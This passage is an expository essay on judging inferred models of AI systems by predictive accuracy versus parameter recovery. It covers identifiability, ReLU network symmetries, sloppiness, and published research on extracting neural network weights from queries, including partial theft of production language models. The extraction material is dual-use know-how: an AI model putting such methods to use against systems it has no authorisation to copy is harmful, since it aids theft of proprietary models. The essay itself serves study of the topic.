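# Predictive accuracy and parameter recovery as criteria for inferred models of AI systems

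## What is inferred, and the two ways to judge it

An inferred model of an AI system is a description that somebody fits to the system's behaviour or internal activity. The system being described, called the target system, is a trained neural network or an agent that runs on one. Its developers trained it instead of writing it out rule by rule. Training adjusted the network's weights, a very long list of numbers, until the outputs were good enough, but it produced no account of how the finished network works. People therefore build a second model of the system, some to copy a product and others to find out what a system will do in a situation where nobody has yet observed it.

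The most literal kind of inferred model is a copy of the weights. An outsider sends the network many thousands of inputs, records the outputs, and solves for weights that would have produced them. A less ambitious kind is a circuit, the part of the network's computation that, on the researcher's account, produces one behaviour. For example, a circuit might be the few components of a language model that add the numbers when the prompt is a sum. A feature is smaller still, a pattern of internal activity that goes with some recognisable property of the input. One such pattern might be strong whenever the text is in French.

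Observers can infer the remaining two kinds without examining the network's internals. A reward function gives each outcome a score, and an observer infers one by asking which scores would make the agent's behaviour sensible. If a delivery robot keeps going the long way round a lawn, the observer may conclude that its reward is −1 for an ordinary step and −10 for a step on grass. A model of choices (a behavioural model) is a formula for how often a system picks one option over another. If an observer offers a language model a few hundred choices between a sure sum and a gamble, a formula with a single number for risk aversion might reproduce most of its picks.

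### The two scores

Write $\theta^{*}$ for the parameters that generated the target's behaviour and $\hat\theta$ for the inferred ones. The recovery error is the distance between them:

$$E_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \hat\theta - \theta^{*} \rVert$$

The distance between the inferred and true parameters is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each parameter. Parameter recovery is good when this distance is small. However, some differences are only relabelling. If two units inside a network swap places and keep all their connections, the list of weights changes but the network's behaviour does not. A fair score therefore requires aligning the two lists before measuring the distance.

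The prediction error ignores the parameters and compares outputs. With $f$ for the target, $\hat f$ for the inferred model and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the test cases,

$$E_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(\hat f(x_i),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

where $D$ is whatever measure of disagreement suits the output, for instance the absolute difference between two numbers. Predictive accuracy is high when the average is low. The figure means very little without the list of test cases. Most often the list consists of held-out data: cases from the same source as the fitting data, which the modeller kept back. A model that had merely memorised its fitting data would get a perfect score on those data and could fail on everything else.

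*Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (Scholz and Bürkner, 2022) makes the same distinction in statistics, between parameter recoverability and predictive performance. Anyone with new observations can check a prediction, but checking recovery requires the true parameters. According to the paper, researchers can therefore study recovery directly only in artificial settings where the true process is known.

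Neural networks are a partial exception, because their weights exist in a file, and anyone who has it can check a claimed copy against it number by number. There is no such file for the true circuit, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, disagree about whether a true circuit exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, describes much of the field as a search for the one true algorithm behind a behaviour, but takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a useful model for predicting and controlling the system. Rewards are even less clear, because although developers may well have trained an agent on a reward they wrote down, that does not guarantee that the finished agent pursues it, or that any single scoring of outcomes underlies its behaviour. Presumably nobody set a risk-aversion parameter in the language model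 that chooses between gambles, either.

When the true parameters are unknown, researchers can test recovery on synthetic data generated from known ones. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) does this with a model of choices made by people rather than AI systems. It fits the model to 73 participants, then treats each participant's fitted parameters as the true parameters of a synthetic chooser, generates 20 artificial datasets from each, refits the model and compares the recovered averages with the originals. It also draws synthetic choosers at random for models with one to nine parameters and correlates the true values with the recovered ones. Two of the parameters were recovered best at every model size, while three exponents were generally the least reliable. These tests evaluate the fitting procedure and give no evidence that any of the 73 people really chooses by the formula.

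### A target with two numbers in it

A very small target is enough to make the two scores disagree. Suppose the target multiplies its input by $a$ and then multiplies the result by $b$:

$$f(x) = b(ax), \qquad a = 2,\; b = 3$$

The intermediate value $ax$ represents a network's internal activity, which someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't observe. One inferred model, the far model, has $a = 6$ and $b = 1$. Its recovery error is $\sqrt{(6-2)^2 + (1-3)^2} = \sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, but its predictions are perfect because $1 \times 6x$ and $3 \times 2x$ are the same function. Another, the near model, has $a = 2$ and $b = 3.1$. Its recovery error is only 0.1, but it computes $6.2x$ where the target computes $6x$, so its predictions are off by 0.2 at $x = 1$ and by 2 at $x = 10$.

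More held-out data will not distinguish the far model from the target. Every pair of numbers with $ab = 6$ gives exactly the target's output on every input. These pairs form an equivalence class, the set of all parameter settings that the permitted observations cannot tell apart. A parameter is identifiable if it has the same value throughout the class. Here neither $a$ nor $b$ is identifiable, but their product is. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point for regulators that accuracy on observed outcomes cannot certify an explanation in terms of something hidden, because the evidence is limited in what it can establish, however many examples are added.

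Different observations can help, though. A perturbation, or intervention, is a change to the target's inputs, internal parts or surroundings, made to test a prediction. If we fix the target's hidden value $ax$ at 1, whatever the input, the target outputs 3. When we fix the models' own hidden values at 1 in the same way, the far model outputs 1 and the near model outputs 3.1.

| Inferred model | Recovery error | Prediction error at x = 1 | Prediction error with hidden value fixed at 1 |
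|---|---|---|---|
| Far model (a = 6, b = 1) | 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Near model (a = 2, b = 3.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The perturbation reverses the two models' ranking on prediction, so that it now matches their ranking on recovery. It also shrinks the equivalence class to a single point. Fixing the hidden value at 1 shows that $b$ is 3, and the ordinary inputs show that $ab$ is 6, so $a$ must be 2. Identifiability therefore depends on which observations are permitted. An engineer with access to the internals may easily read off a parameter that a customer who only sends queries cannot determine.

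A recovery score needs a stated list of harmless changes, just as a prediction score needs a stated list of test cases. For the customer, moving a factor of three from $b$ to $a$ is arguably just another harmless relabelling. If so, the score should measure the distance from each model to the closest member of the equivalence class, which makes the recovery error 0 for the far model and about 0.05 for the near model. For the engineer who can fix the hidden value, the move isn't harmless, so the recovery error of 4.5 is still correct.

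*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* builds this dependence into its definition of an explanation, which is a simpler surrogate for the target. To judge an explanation, a researcher must declare which questions it should answer, how often each comes up, what form the explanation may take, and how to measure the error in an answer. The questions can include "what would the network output if we forced this activation to that value?" In the small example, if half the questions are about the output at $x = 1$ and half are about the output with the hidden value fixed at 1, the far model's average error is 1 and the near model's is 0.15. If all the questions are about ordinary inputs, the far model has the lower average error.

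One perturbation was enough to settle the question for $b(ax)$ because it has a single path from input to output. The same position paper points out that large networks often contain several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own to produce the same behaviour, and calls this overdetermination. A researcher can then intervene on the internals and still be left with incompatible explanations that all pass. The paper recommends asking richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions. It distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, the simpler case in which many models fit the same observations, for which it recommends narrowing the class of allowed explanations.

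### Where the question comes from

Economists had worked out most of this by the middle of the twentieth century, with markets in place of networks. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, starts from a single good whose price $p$ and quantity $q$ satisfy two equations at once:

$$q + \alpha p + \varepsilon = u \;\;\text{(demand)}, \qquad q + \gamma p + \eta = v \;\;\text{(supply)}$$

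Here $u$ and $v$ are unobserved random shifts, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are constants, and the only restrictions from theory are that demand slopes down ($\alpha > 0$) and supply slopes up ($\gamma < 0$). Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations. He adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand equation. He then adds two fifths of the demand equation to three fifths of the supply equation and presents that as the supply equation. If the true values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are 1 and −1, the false ones are 1/3 and −1/5, which have the right signs but the wrong sizes. All data that satisfy the true pair of equations also satisfy the false pair. Without further assumptions about the random shifts, a statistician cannot detect the substitution from any number of observations.

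The economist can identify the demand equation with a variable that enters only the supply equation. Suppose rainfall affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it. Any equation that mixes some supply into demand would then contain rainfall, which doesn't belong in the demand equation, so the two can be told apart. Identifying the supply equation would require a variable that shifts only demand, such as consumers' income. Rainfall does roughly what fixing the hidden value did for $b(ax)$, because it changes one part of the mechanism and leaves the other unchanged. The economist relies on natural changes in rainfall, whereas someone with access to a network's internals can set the hidden value directly.

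This identification fails if rain does not affect supply, but data can show whether it does. Koopmans concludes more generally that identifiability can be tested statistically, because it depends only on the distribution of the observations. This matters when the true parameters cannot be known. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022), a taxonomy of the qualities people want in statistical models, likewise describes identification as the only aspect of parameter recovery that researchers can study directly on real data.

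A year later, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) stated the problem in general form in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* and noted that psychologists and biologists had been encountering versions of it for years. They set sampling error aside by supposing that the investigator knows the distribution of the observations exactly, and asked what would remain undetermined. They also warned against choosing a model's assumptions in order to get an identifiable answer. In the small example, assuming that $b$ is 1 makes $a$ identifiable but gives it the wrong value, 6. *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, a later econometrics paper, separates the senses of "identifiable" that this assumption conflates. An estimate can be unique without corresponding to the thing one wanted, and it can correspond to something real without being what one's theory takes it to be. If a procedure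 always returns exactly one circuit, its answer is unique, but that alone is not evidence of correspondence.

Statistics developed around recovery, which statisticians call inference. In 2001 Leo Breiman contrasted that tradition with a second culture focused mainly on prediction. David Cox replied that predictive success "is not the primary basis for model choice" (quoted in *Econométrie et Machine Learning*, 2017).

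Machine learning chose prediction as its criterion. Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression Implementation from Scratch* has the reader generate data from known parameters (weights 2 and −3.4, offset 4.2) and then fit a linear model to that data. In one run the learned values miss by about 0.14, 0.15 and 0.21, a recovery error of roughly 0.3. The chapter cautions against taking recovery for granted, because deep networks have no unique solution for the parameters and even a linear model allows exact recovery only when no input feature is a linear combination of the others. It adds that machine learning practitioners often care less about true parameters than about "parameters that lead to highly accurate prediction", an idea it credits to Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory. A newer chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression*, also notes that redundant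 features leave infinitely many weight vectors with the same minimum loss, and it names low error on unseen data as the ultimate goal. Systems biologists, who fit models with many parameters to few measurements, have given one another similar advice.

The textbook's advice applies to fitting a network to the world, where many settings of the weights work equally well and it hardly matters which one training finds. When the network is itself the target, the setting that training happened to find is the $\theta^{*}$ in the recovery score. Whether recovering it matters depends on how the inferred model will be used. The far model is good enough for a customer who wants only the outputs of $b(ax)$, but an engineer who relies on it to alter the hidden value will be off by a factor of three.

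## Network weights: what behaviour fixes and what it leaves open

In $b(ax)$, the outputs fix only the product of $a$ and $b$. Every hidden unit of a real network has a similar freedom, and reordering the units also leaves the outputs unchanged. Mathematicians can say quite precisely how much freedom this leaves in the weights, which nobody can yet do for circuits or rewards. The weights have much less freedom than $b(ax)$ would suggest, although experiments still fall far short of what the theorems allow.

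Most of the results concern ReLU units (short for rectified linear units). Such a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it is not:

$$h(x) = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

The units are arranged in layers. In a fully connected network, each unit takes every output of the previous layer as input, and the last layer computes weighted sums without setting negative values to 0.

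### Reordering and rescaling

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) describes two changes that leave the outputs of any deep ReLU network unchanged, one of which is reordering the units within a layer. The next layer then adds up the same numbers in a different order.

The other is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by some number $c > 0$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. Take a unit with one input, an incoming weight of 2, a bias of −4 and an outgoing weight of 3, and let $c$ be 10:

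| | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight | Contribution at x = 1 | Contribution at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | −4 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Rescaled unit | 20 | −40 | 0.3 | 0 | 18 |

At $x = 5$ the original unit computes $2 \times 5 - 4 = 6$ and passes on $3 \times 6 = 18$, while the rescaled unit computes 60 and passes on $0.3 \times 60 = 18$. At $x = 1$ both totals are negative, so both units output 0. The two units match on every input because $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$ whenever $c$ is positive. This identity fails for negative $c$. For example, with $c = -1$ the rescaled unit would contribute 0 at $x = 5$ instead of 18.

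Eight units can be ordered in $8! = 40{,}320$ ways, so reordering alone gives a network with eight hidden layers of eight units $(8!)^8$, or about $7 \times 10^{36}$, equivalent versions. Rescaling cannot be counted this way because each of the 64 hidden units can be rescaled independently by any positive $c$ without changing the network's behaviour.

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network can be rescaled without changing the network's function, which reduces by one the number of independent quantities that behaviour can fix. If the network reads 784-pixel images and has 64 hidden units and one output, it has 6,793 weights and biases, and behaviour can fix at most 6,793 − 64 = 6,729 independent quantities. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that this limit is exact for every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units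 wide. For these architectures, the functional dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the parameters can change the function, equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units.

### Comparing two lists of weights

Rescaling makes the raw distance between two lists of weights even less meaningful than reordering does, because it can make the distance arbitrarily large. The two units in the table behave identically, but their parameters are about 40 apart. With $c = 1000$, they would be about 4,470 apart.

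To align two networks, Rolnick and Körding first scale each unit's incoming weights to length 1. In the example, dividing the original pair (2, −4) by its length gives (0.447, −0.894), and dividing (20, −40) by its length gives the same pair. To compensate, they multiply each outgoing weight by the corresponding length, which gives 13.4 in both cases. They then account for reordering within the layer by pairing each unit in the copy with the unit in the target that it most resembles.

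Another option is to ignore length and compare only the directions of the weight vectors, for instance by cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Either method removes only known symmetries. If a network has another symmetry, part of the remaining distance will come from differences that do not affect its behaviour, and the copy will look worse than it is. Alignment also does not account for the many weight settings that behave almost identically but are not related by an exact symmetry.

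### What the outputs determine in principle

In the early 1990s, Sussmann, and separately Albertini and Sontag, proved that behaviour fixes the weights of suitable networks with one hidden layer. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, extended this to any number of layers. His units output $\tanh(z/2)$, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, where $z$ is the unit's weighted sum plus its bias. Doubling $z$ does not double the output, so adjusting the outgoing weights cannot compensate for rescaling the incoming ones. But if all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias change sign, its output changes sign too, and flipping the signs of its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

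The theorem is that if two such networks satisfy some mild conditions and give the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers and units, and their weights differ only by reorderings and sign flips. For eight layers of eight units, the equivalence class has $2^{64} \times (8!)^8$ members, or about $1.3 \times 10^{56}$, all of which are the same network with different labels.

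Fefferman and Markel list the conditions in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, a short account of the proof. No weight or bias may be zero, no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value, and the ratio of two weights that leave the same unit may not be a simple fraction. Randomly drawn weights meet all these conditions with probability 1. Some such conditions are necessary because, when two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and biases, the network's output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights.

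The proof lets the input be a complex number. The function $\tanh(z/2)$ blows up at the odd multiples of $\pi i$. Suppose a first-layer unit has weight 2, bias 1 and input $t$. Its output blows up wherever $2t + 1$ is an odd multiple of $\pi i$, which is a vertical column of points at $-0.5$, spaced $\pi$ apart. The spacing is $2\pi$ divided by the size of the weight, so it gives that size, and the position of the column then gives the bias. In deeper layers, infinitely many blow-up points cluster around each blow-up point of the layer before. Fefferman and Markel find the depth of the network by counting the levels of clustering, and then solve for the weights one layer at a time.

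Nobody could run this on a real network, because it needs exact outputs and extending a measured function to complex inputs magnifies even tiny errors. But the theorem matters for the choice of criterion, because it means that for these networks, a model with zero prediction error on every input also has zero recovery error after alignment. The two scores disagree only when somebody has tested a subset of the inputs or tolerated some error.

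*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that the test need not cover every input, because $2q + 1$ inputs can be enough to determine the function of a network with $q$ parameters. For the network with 6,793 parameters, that would be 13,587 inputs. If the observer can also see the activity of the hidden layers, the number needed grows only with the width of the widest layer.

### Reading weights from the boundaries of a ReLU network

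ReLU networks need a different argument, which is easier to picture. The unit in the table contributes $3\max(0, 2x - 4)$, whose graph is flat up to $x = 2$ and then rises with slope 6. The position of the kink shows that the bias is −2 times the incoming weight. If we know which side is flat, the change in slope shows that the product of the incoming and outgoing weights is 6. Nothing else can be recovered from the graph, because all that remains is the choice of $c$, which does not affect it.

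With more inputs, the kink becomes a boundary between regions of the input space. Inside each region, a ReLU network's output is a linear function of its inputs, and at each boundary some unit switches on or off. The boundary of a first-layer unit is a straight line (a flat surface with many inputs), and its equation gives the unit's weights and bias up to scale and sign. The boundaries of later units bend where they cross those of earlier units, and the size of each bend depends on the weight connecting the two units.

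A small network in *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. It has inputs $x$ and $y$, three units in its first layer and two in its second, and these five units divide the plane into 18 regions. In the first layer, unit A computes $x + y + 1$ and unit C computes $0.5x + 2y - 5$. One second-layer unit has a weight of 2 on A, a weight of −1 on C and a bias of −2. Where A is the only first-layer unit on, this second-layer unit computes $2(x + y + 1) - 2 = 2x + 2y$, so its boundary is the diagonal line $x + y = 0$. Where C is also on, it computes $1.5x + 5$, so its boundary is vertical.

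An observer can infer the ratio of C's weight to A's from the bend alone. When C switches on, $y$ drops out of the boundary's equation. C contains $2y$ where A contains $y$, so C's weight must be minus one half of A's (the actual weights are −1 for C and 2 for A). The observer can't determine either weight separately, but their overall scale doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

Rolnick and Körding turn this into a theorem. It requires that the network's output follow a different linear function on each side of every boundary, and that the boundaries of any two connected units cross. Except for a set of networks that has zero probability of being drawn at random, the boundaries then determine the number of layers, the number of units and all the hidden weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling. They also tested this on small networks, some untrained, some trained on handwritten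 digits and some trained to memorise random points. They recovered the first layers of networks with up to four layers, and the second layers of two-layer networks, to high precision apart from a small fraction of second-layer weights.

### Exceptions

Behaviour does not determine every weight in a network. Suppose one unit is always off when the unit feeding it is on. The connection between them then never carries a signal that reaches the output, so a slight change in its weight has no effect, and observing behaviour cannot reveal the weight's exact value. Rolnick and Körding point out that a randomly drawn network has a positive chance of having this kind of extra freedom. In an eight-layer network that Liu and colleagues trained on digits, 104 of the 6,728 weights connect units that are never both on in the region they studied.

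Not all the extra freedom comes from units that the network could do without. Grillo and Montúfar construct settings in which no unit is removable but the parameters can still vary continuously without changing any output. They also show that every architecture at least two wide has a setting that behaviour fixes up to the two symmetries, and that the same is true of all settings close enough to it. Despite the paper's title, this theorem about most architectures doesn't establish that most settings of a given architecture are identifiable.

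*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that, in networks with a narrow layer, the signs of the second layer's weights and biases determine whether a typical setting is identifiable. One requirement is that no second-layer unit has only negative weights and a negative bias. Such a unit never switches on, because its inputs are outputs of ReLU units and are never negative, so its weights could be any other negative numbers without changing the network's output. If signs were random, a unit with eight inputs would have a 1 in 512 chance of having only negative weights and a negative bias.

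For a ReLU network, therefore, perfect prediction on every input implies recovery only if the particular setting is identifiable, which has to be checked.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Perfect prediction everywhere is in any case more than most copiers want. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate the possible aims. They dismiss an exact copy of the weights at once, because input-output behaviour can at best reveal which equivalence class the target belongs to. The most demanding aim left is functional equivalence, which means $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input. Below that come two probabilities, written here for a network that assigns each input a label:

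$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr\big(\hat f(x) = f(x)\big), \qquad \text{task accuracy} = \Pr\big(\hat f(x) = y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and the inputs come from some stated source. Fidelity measures how often the copy matches the target, which is what predictive accuracy means for inferred models. Task accuracy measures how often the copy is correct, so it rates the copy as a rival product and gives little information about the target. Suppose a target labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly. A copy that repeats all its answers, including the ten mistakes, has a fidelity of 100% and a task accuracy of 90%. A copy that labels all 100 correctly has a fidelity of 90% and a task accuracy of 100%.

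A new network trained on the target's answers can come close to the target's task accuracy and agree with it on most inputs. Jagielski and colleagues used 4,000 answers from a target trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The target's task accuracy was 95.75% and the copy's was 93.29%, and the two agreed on 93.99% of the test images.

Their next experiment shows that such agreement guarantees little. They repeatedly trained copies on the same pictures of clothing, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Fidelity was 93.4% on held-out test images but only 60.2% on random noise. When they fixed both, leaving only tiny irregularities in the hardware, the figures rose to just 93.7% and 65.7%. The outputs on noise depended heavily on chance differences in training that had little effect on the outputs for held-out images.

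Testing also cannot fully settle whether two networks are functionally equivalent. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero on all but a minute fraction of their inputs. With 24 hidden units and pixels that take 256 values, the fraction can be as small as 1 in $256^8$, or about 1 in $2 \times 10^{19}$, so no feasible number of queries is likely to find a nonzero output. They also prove that deciding functional equivalence is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They could still recover weights directly for trained networks with one hidden layer, which are far less contrived.

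### Recovery by training oversized students

In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) use training to recover a network's weights, even though the differences in weights between repeated runs would seem to rule this out. They call the target network the teacher and the networks trained to imitate it students. Students with the same shape as the teacher get stuck during training. For one teacher with four hidden units, none of the 20 students of that size reached zero error.

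Students wider than the teacher imitate it much better, because far more settings of their weights reproduce it exactly. But they have more units than the teacher, so even a wide student that imitates it perfectly has not recovered its weights. However, a student with zero error must contain each of the teacher's units at least once, and its extra units are redundant in predictable ways. Some are duplicates that split a unit's outgoing weight (a weight of 3 might appear as 1 and 2), some cancel each other out, and others add only a constant.

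Martinelli and colleagues train several oversized student networks and group their hidden units by the direction of their incoming weights. Units matching the teacher's recur across students, whereas the surplus units differ from one student to the next. The researchers therefore keep the large groups, merge each into a single unit, and then train the smaller network further. For deep networks, they work one layer at a time.

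They built 150 artificial teacher networks with one hidden layer, many of them computing awkward checkerboard-like functions. With students four times as wide as the teacher, the method recovered 118 teachers, or 79%. Of the 118 rebuilt networks, 111 had exactly the right number of units, and the other seven had at most four too many. They counted a teacher as recovered when the rebuilt network's error was below $10^{-14}$, so the 79% measures predictive accuracy as a proxy for parameter recovery. The proxy seems fair at that precision when the number of units is also right.

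The results on networks trained on real images are less exact. The method rebuilt one network of 256 units, trained on handwritten digits, with about 258 units whose incoming weights had an average cosine distance of 0.0002 from the originals. The paper's abstract claims less than 10% excess in layer size, but 5 of the 15 networks in its main comparison exceed that. The worst is a ReLU network of 64 units trained on CIFAR-10, which the method rebuilt with about 123. The recovered weight directions were close to the originals, and the copy's outputs matched the target's to within about 0.002, so comparing outputs alone would not reveal that the copy was nearly twice the size of the original.

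Recovery did not require access to the target's training data. A teacher trained on digits could be recovered about as well from its responses to pictures of clothing as from its responses to digits. The method does need the teacher's numerical outputs, not just its chosen label. Getting the error of large students low enough also takes a lot of computation, which has so far restricted the method to small networks.

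### Eight layers, and a count that misleads

Liu and colleagues (2025, last revised 2026) use the boundaries to reach deeper layers. Earlier attempts had stalled at about the third hidden layer. Theirs is the first to recover eight-layer networks from start to finish without assuming part of the answer at any step. The method assumes generous access. The target is a fully connected ReLU network that returns its raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. The person copying it knows the number and size of its layers and can submit any input.

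They relax functional equivalence so that they can measure it. Two networks are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a region $S$ of the input space if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\left(\left|\frac{\hat f(x) - f(x)}{f(x)}\right| \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

$\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable relative error, and $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which the copy may exceed it. For the eight-layer networks with eight units per layer, the relative error was at most $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ on 73% of the input space.

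| Target | Weights recovered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs, 8 units per layer | 99.90% | 73.5% |
| Handwritten digits, 8 units per layer | 99.68% | 74.8% |
| Handwritten digits, 16 units per layer | stopped at layer 7 | none for the whole network |

The percentages in the middle column exclude weights that cannot affect any output in the region. Even so, a copy with 99.7% of the weights is reliable on only three quarters of the inputs. This is partly because most of the weights are easy to recover. In the smaller digit network, the easy ones are the 6,272 weights, out of 6,728, that connect the 784 pixels to the first layer. From the fifth hidden layer on, the share recovered was between 85% and 93%, but those layers have so few weights that they barely affect the total.

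Some weights also matter for many more inputs than others. In the seventh layer of the same network, a single missing weight connects two units that are both on for 11% of all inputs, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of that layer's losses to it. They therefore consider a count of recovered weights insufficient and propose coverage instead, which is the proportion of inputs in the region for which the output does not depend on any unrecovered weight. They estimate coverage by running many random inputs through the network and checking which units switch on.

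Coverage usefully combines the two criteria by starting from a recovery score and weighting each failure by its effect on prediction. Unlike $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-equivalence, it needs no choice of tolerance, and it separates errors due to missing weights from errors due to rounding. In the covered part of the digit network, the relative error was only about $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

The 73% figure depends on the choice of input region. Liu and colleagues use a box that extends 1,000 in each direction from zero. Real images occupy only a tiny part of this box, and nearly every point in it would look like noise. The share of photographs on which the copy works could therefore be higher or lower than 73%.

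The method misses some weights for practical reasons, even though they affect the output. In a separate test on the digit network, in which Liu and colleagues supplied the correct earlier layers each time, it missed 19 such weights. More queries would probably have found 11 of them. The method could not have found the other eight with any number of queries, because the sending unit is off wherever the receiving unit switches on or off. Behaviour still depends on those eight weights, so the method's failure to find them is not evidence that they are unidentifiable.

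Recovering this network in full took under two hours on a desktop processor but required roughly 300 million queries, even though the outputs for 13,587 inputs would in principle contain enough information. With the width doubled to 16, the method stopped at the seventh layer because too much rounding error had built up.

### How far this is from a language model

The larger of the two networks that Liu and colleagues recovered has about 25,000 parameters. A language model with one billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 40,000 times larger. I would not put much weight on extrapolating to that size, given what happened at width 16.

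Liu and colleagues also have more access than a customer of a language model. They can submit any list of numbers and read the output to 64-bit precision, while a customer can submit only text and usually gets text back. Rolnick and Körding concede that adding noise to the outputs would be enough to defeat their method. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues had some success with commercial language models, but only with part of the network.

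Language models also have a different design. Many use smooth units, which have no sharp boundaries to find. They are built around attention, an operation that sets how much each word draws on each of the others, and attention has its own symmetries. A model typically stores two matrices, called the query and key matrices, and uses only their product to compute attention scores. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves every output unchanged. As with the numbers in $b(ax)$, behaviour can fix at most the product of the two matrices.

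Researchers have begun to establish when a network's behaviour determines its weights. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), Brunner and colleagues recover the parameters of a single attention unit, or head, with a number of queries that grows with the square of the input dimension $d$. That is about as good as one could hope for, since a $d \times d$ matrix has $d^2$ entries. Real models run many heads side by side and add up their results, which makes it harder to tell which head contributed what. For that case, Brunner and colleagues prove that behaviour determines the parameters when different heads have parameters in subspaces at right angles to one another, a condition that ordinary training does not enforce. Their extension to transformers, the kind of network that language models use, covers only one-layer models and assumes that another method can already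 recover the ReLU layer.

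## Parameters that barely affect behaviour

Reordering and rescaling leave a network's behaviour exactly the same. Many other changes to its weights alter its behaviour, but too little for any realistic amount of data to reveal. The weights involved are identifiable in theory, but a model fitted to behaviour can get them badly wrong and still predict well. Physicists who found this problem in models of living cells called it sloppiness, and their way of measuring it also works for neural networks.

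### Stiff and sloppy directions

Suppose a target reads two sensors that sit side by side and outputs a weighted sum of their readings:

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, \qquad w_1 = 3,\; w_2 = 2$$

The sensors nearly always agree. A typical reading is about 0.7 in size, and the two readings typically differ by only 0.0014.

Measuring sloppiness starts with a cost, a number for how far an inferred model's behaviour departs from the target's. If the model's weights are off by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, half the average squared difference in output is

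$$C(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta_1 x_1 + \delta_2 x_2)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the cost's second derivatives. It describes how steeply the cost rises as the weights move away from their true values. In this example its entries are just the average products of the inputs:

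$$H = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}[x_1^2] & \mathbb{E}[x_1x_2] \\ \mathbb{E}[x_1x_2] & \mathbb{E}[x_2^2] \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5000005 & 0.4999995 \\ 0.4999995 & 0.5000005 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. This Hessian has an eigenvalue of 1 for raising both weights together and an eigenvalue of $10^{-6}$ for raising one while lowering the other equally. Moving a distance $s$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$. A shift of 1 in the second direction raises it by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-6} \times 1^2 = 5 \times 10^{-7}$, the same as a shift of 0.001 in the first direction, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.001^2$. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy.

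| Inferred model | Weights | Recovery error | Typical prediction error | Error at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by 1 in the sloppy direction | 3.71, 1.29 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| Shifted by 0.001 in the stiff direction | 3.0007, 2.0007 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |

The two models predict ordinary readings equally well, although one model's recovery error is a thousand times the other's. The last column shows what happens if somebody disconnects the second sensor.

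Unlike $a$ and $b$ in $b(ax)$, these weights can be identified from ordinary readings, but only with a very large amount of data. If each recorded output contains random noise of size $\sigma$, the uncertainty in a direction after $n$ observations is $\sigma/\sqrt{n\lambda}$. With 10,000 observations and noise of 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.001 in the stiff direction and 1 in the sloppy one. Reducing the sloppy uncertainty to 0.001 would take 10 billion observations.

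Statisticians get the same result from the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the probability of the observations depends on the parameters. For predictions $y_i(\theta)$ with normally distributed noise, its entries are

$$I_{jk} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_j}\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_k}$$

The inverse of this matrix gives the uncertainties of the fitted parameters, at least when there is plenty of data. In the sensor example, the matrix is the Hessian multiplied by $n/\sigma^2$. This relation holds when the model can reproduce the target exactly. If it can't, the Hessian of the fit has extra terms from the remaining errors.

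### Forty-eight parameters and 68 measurements

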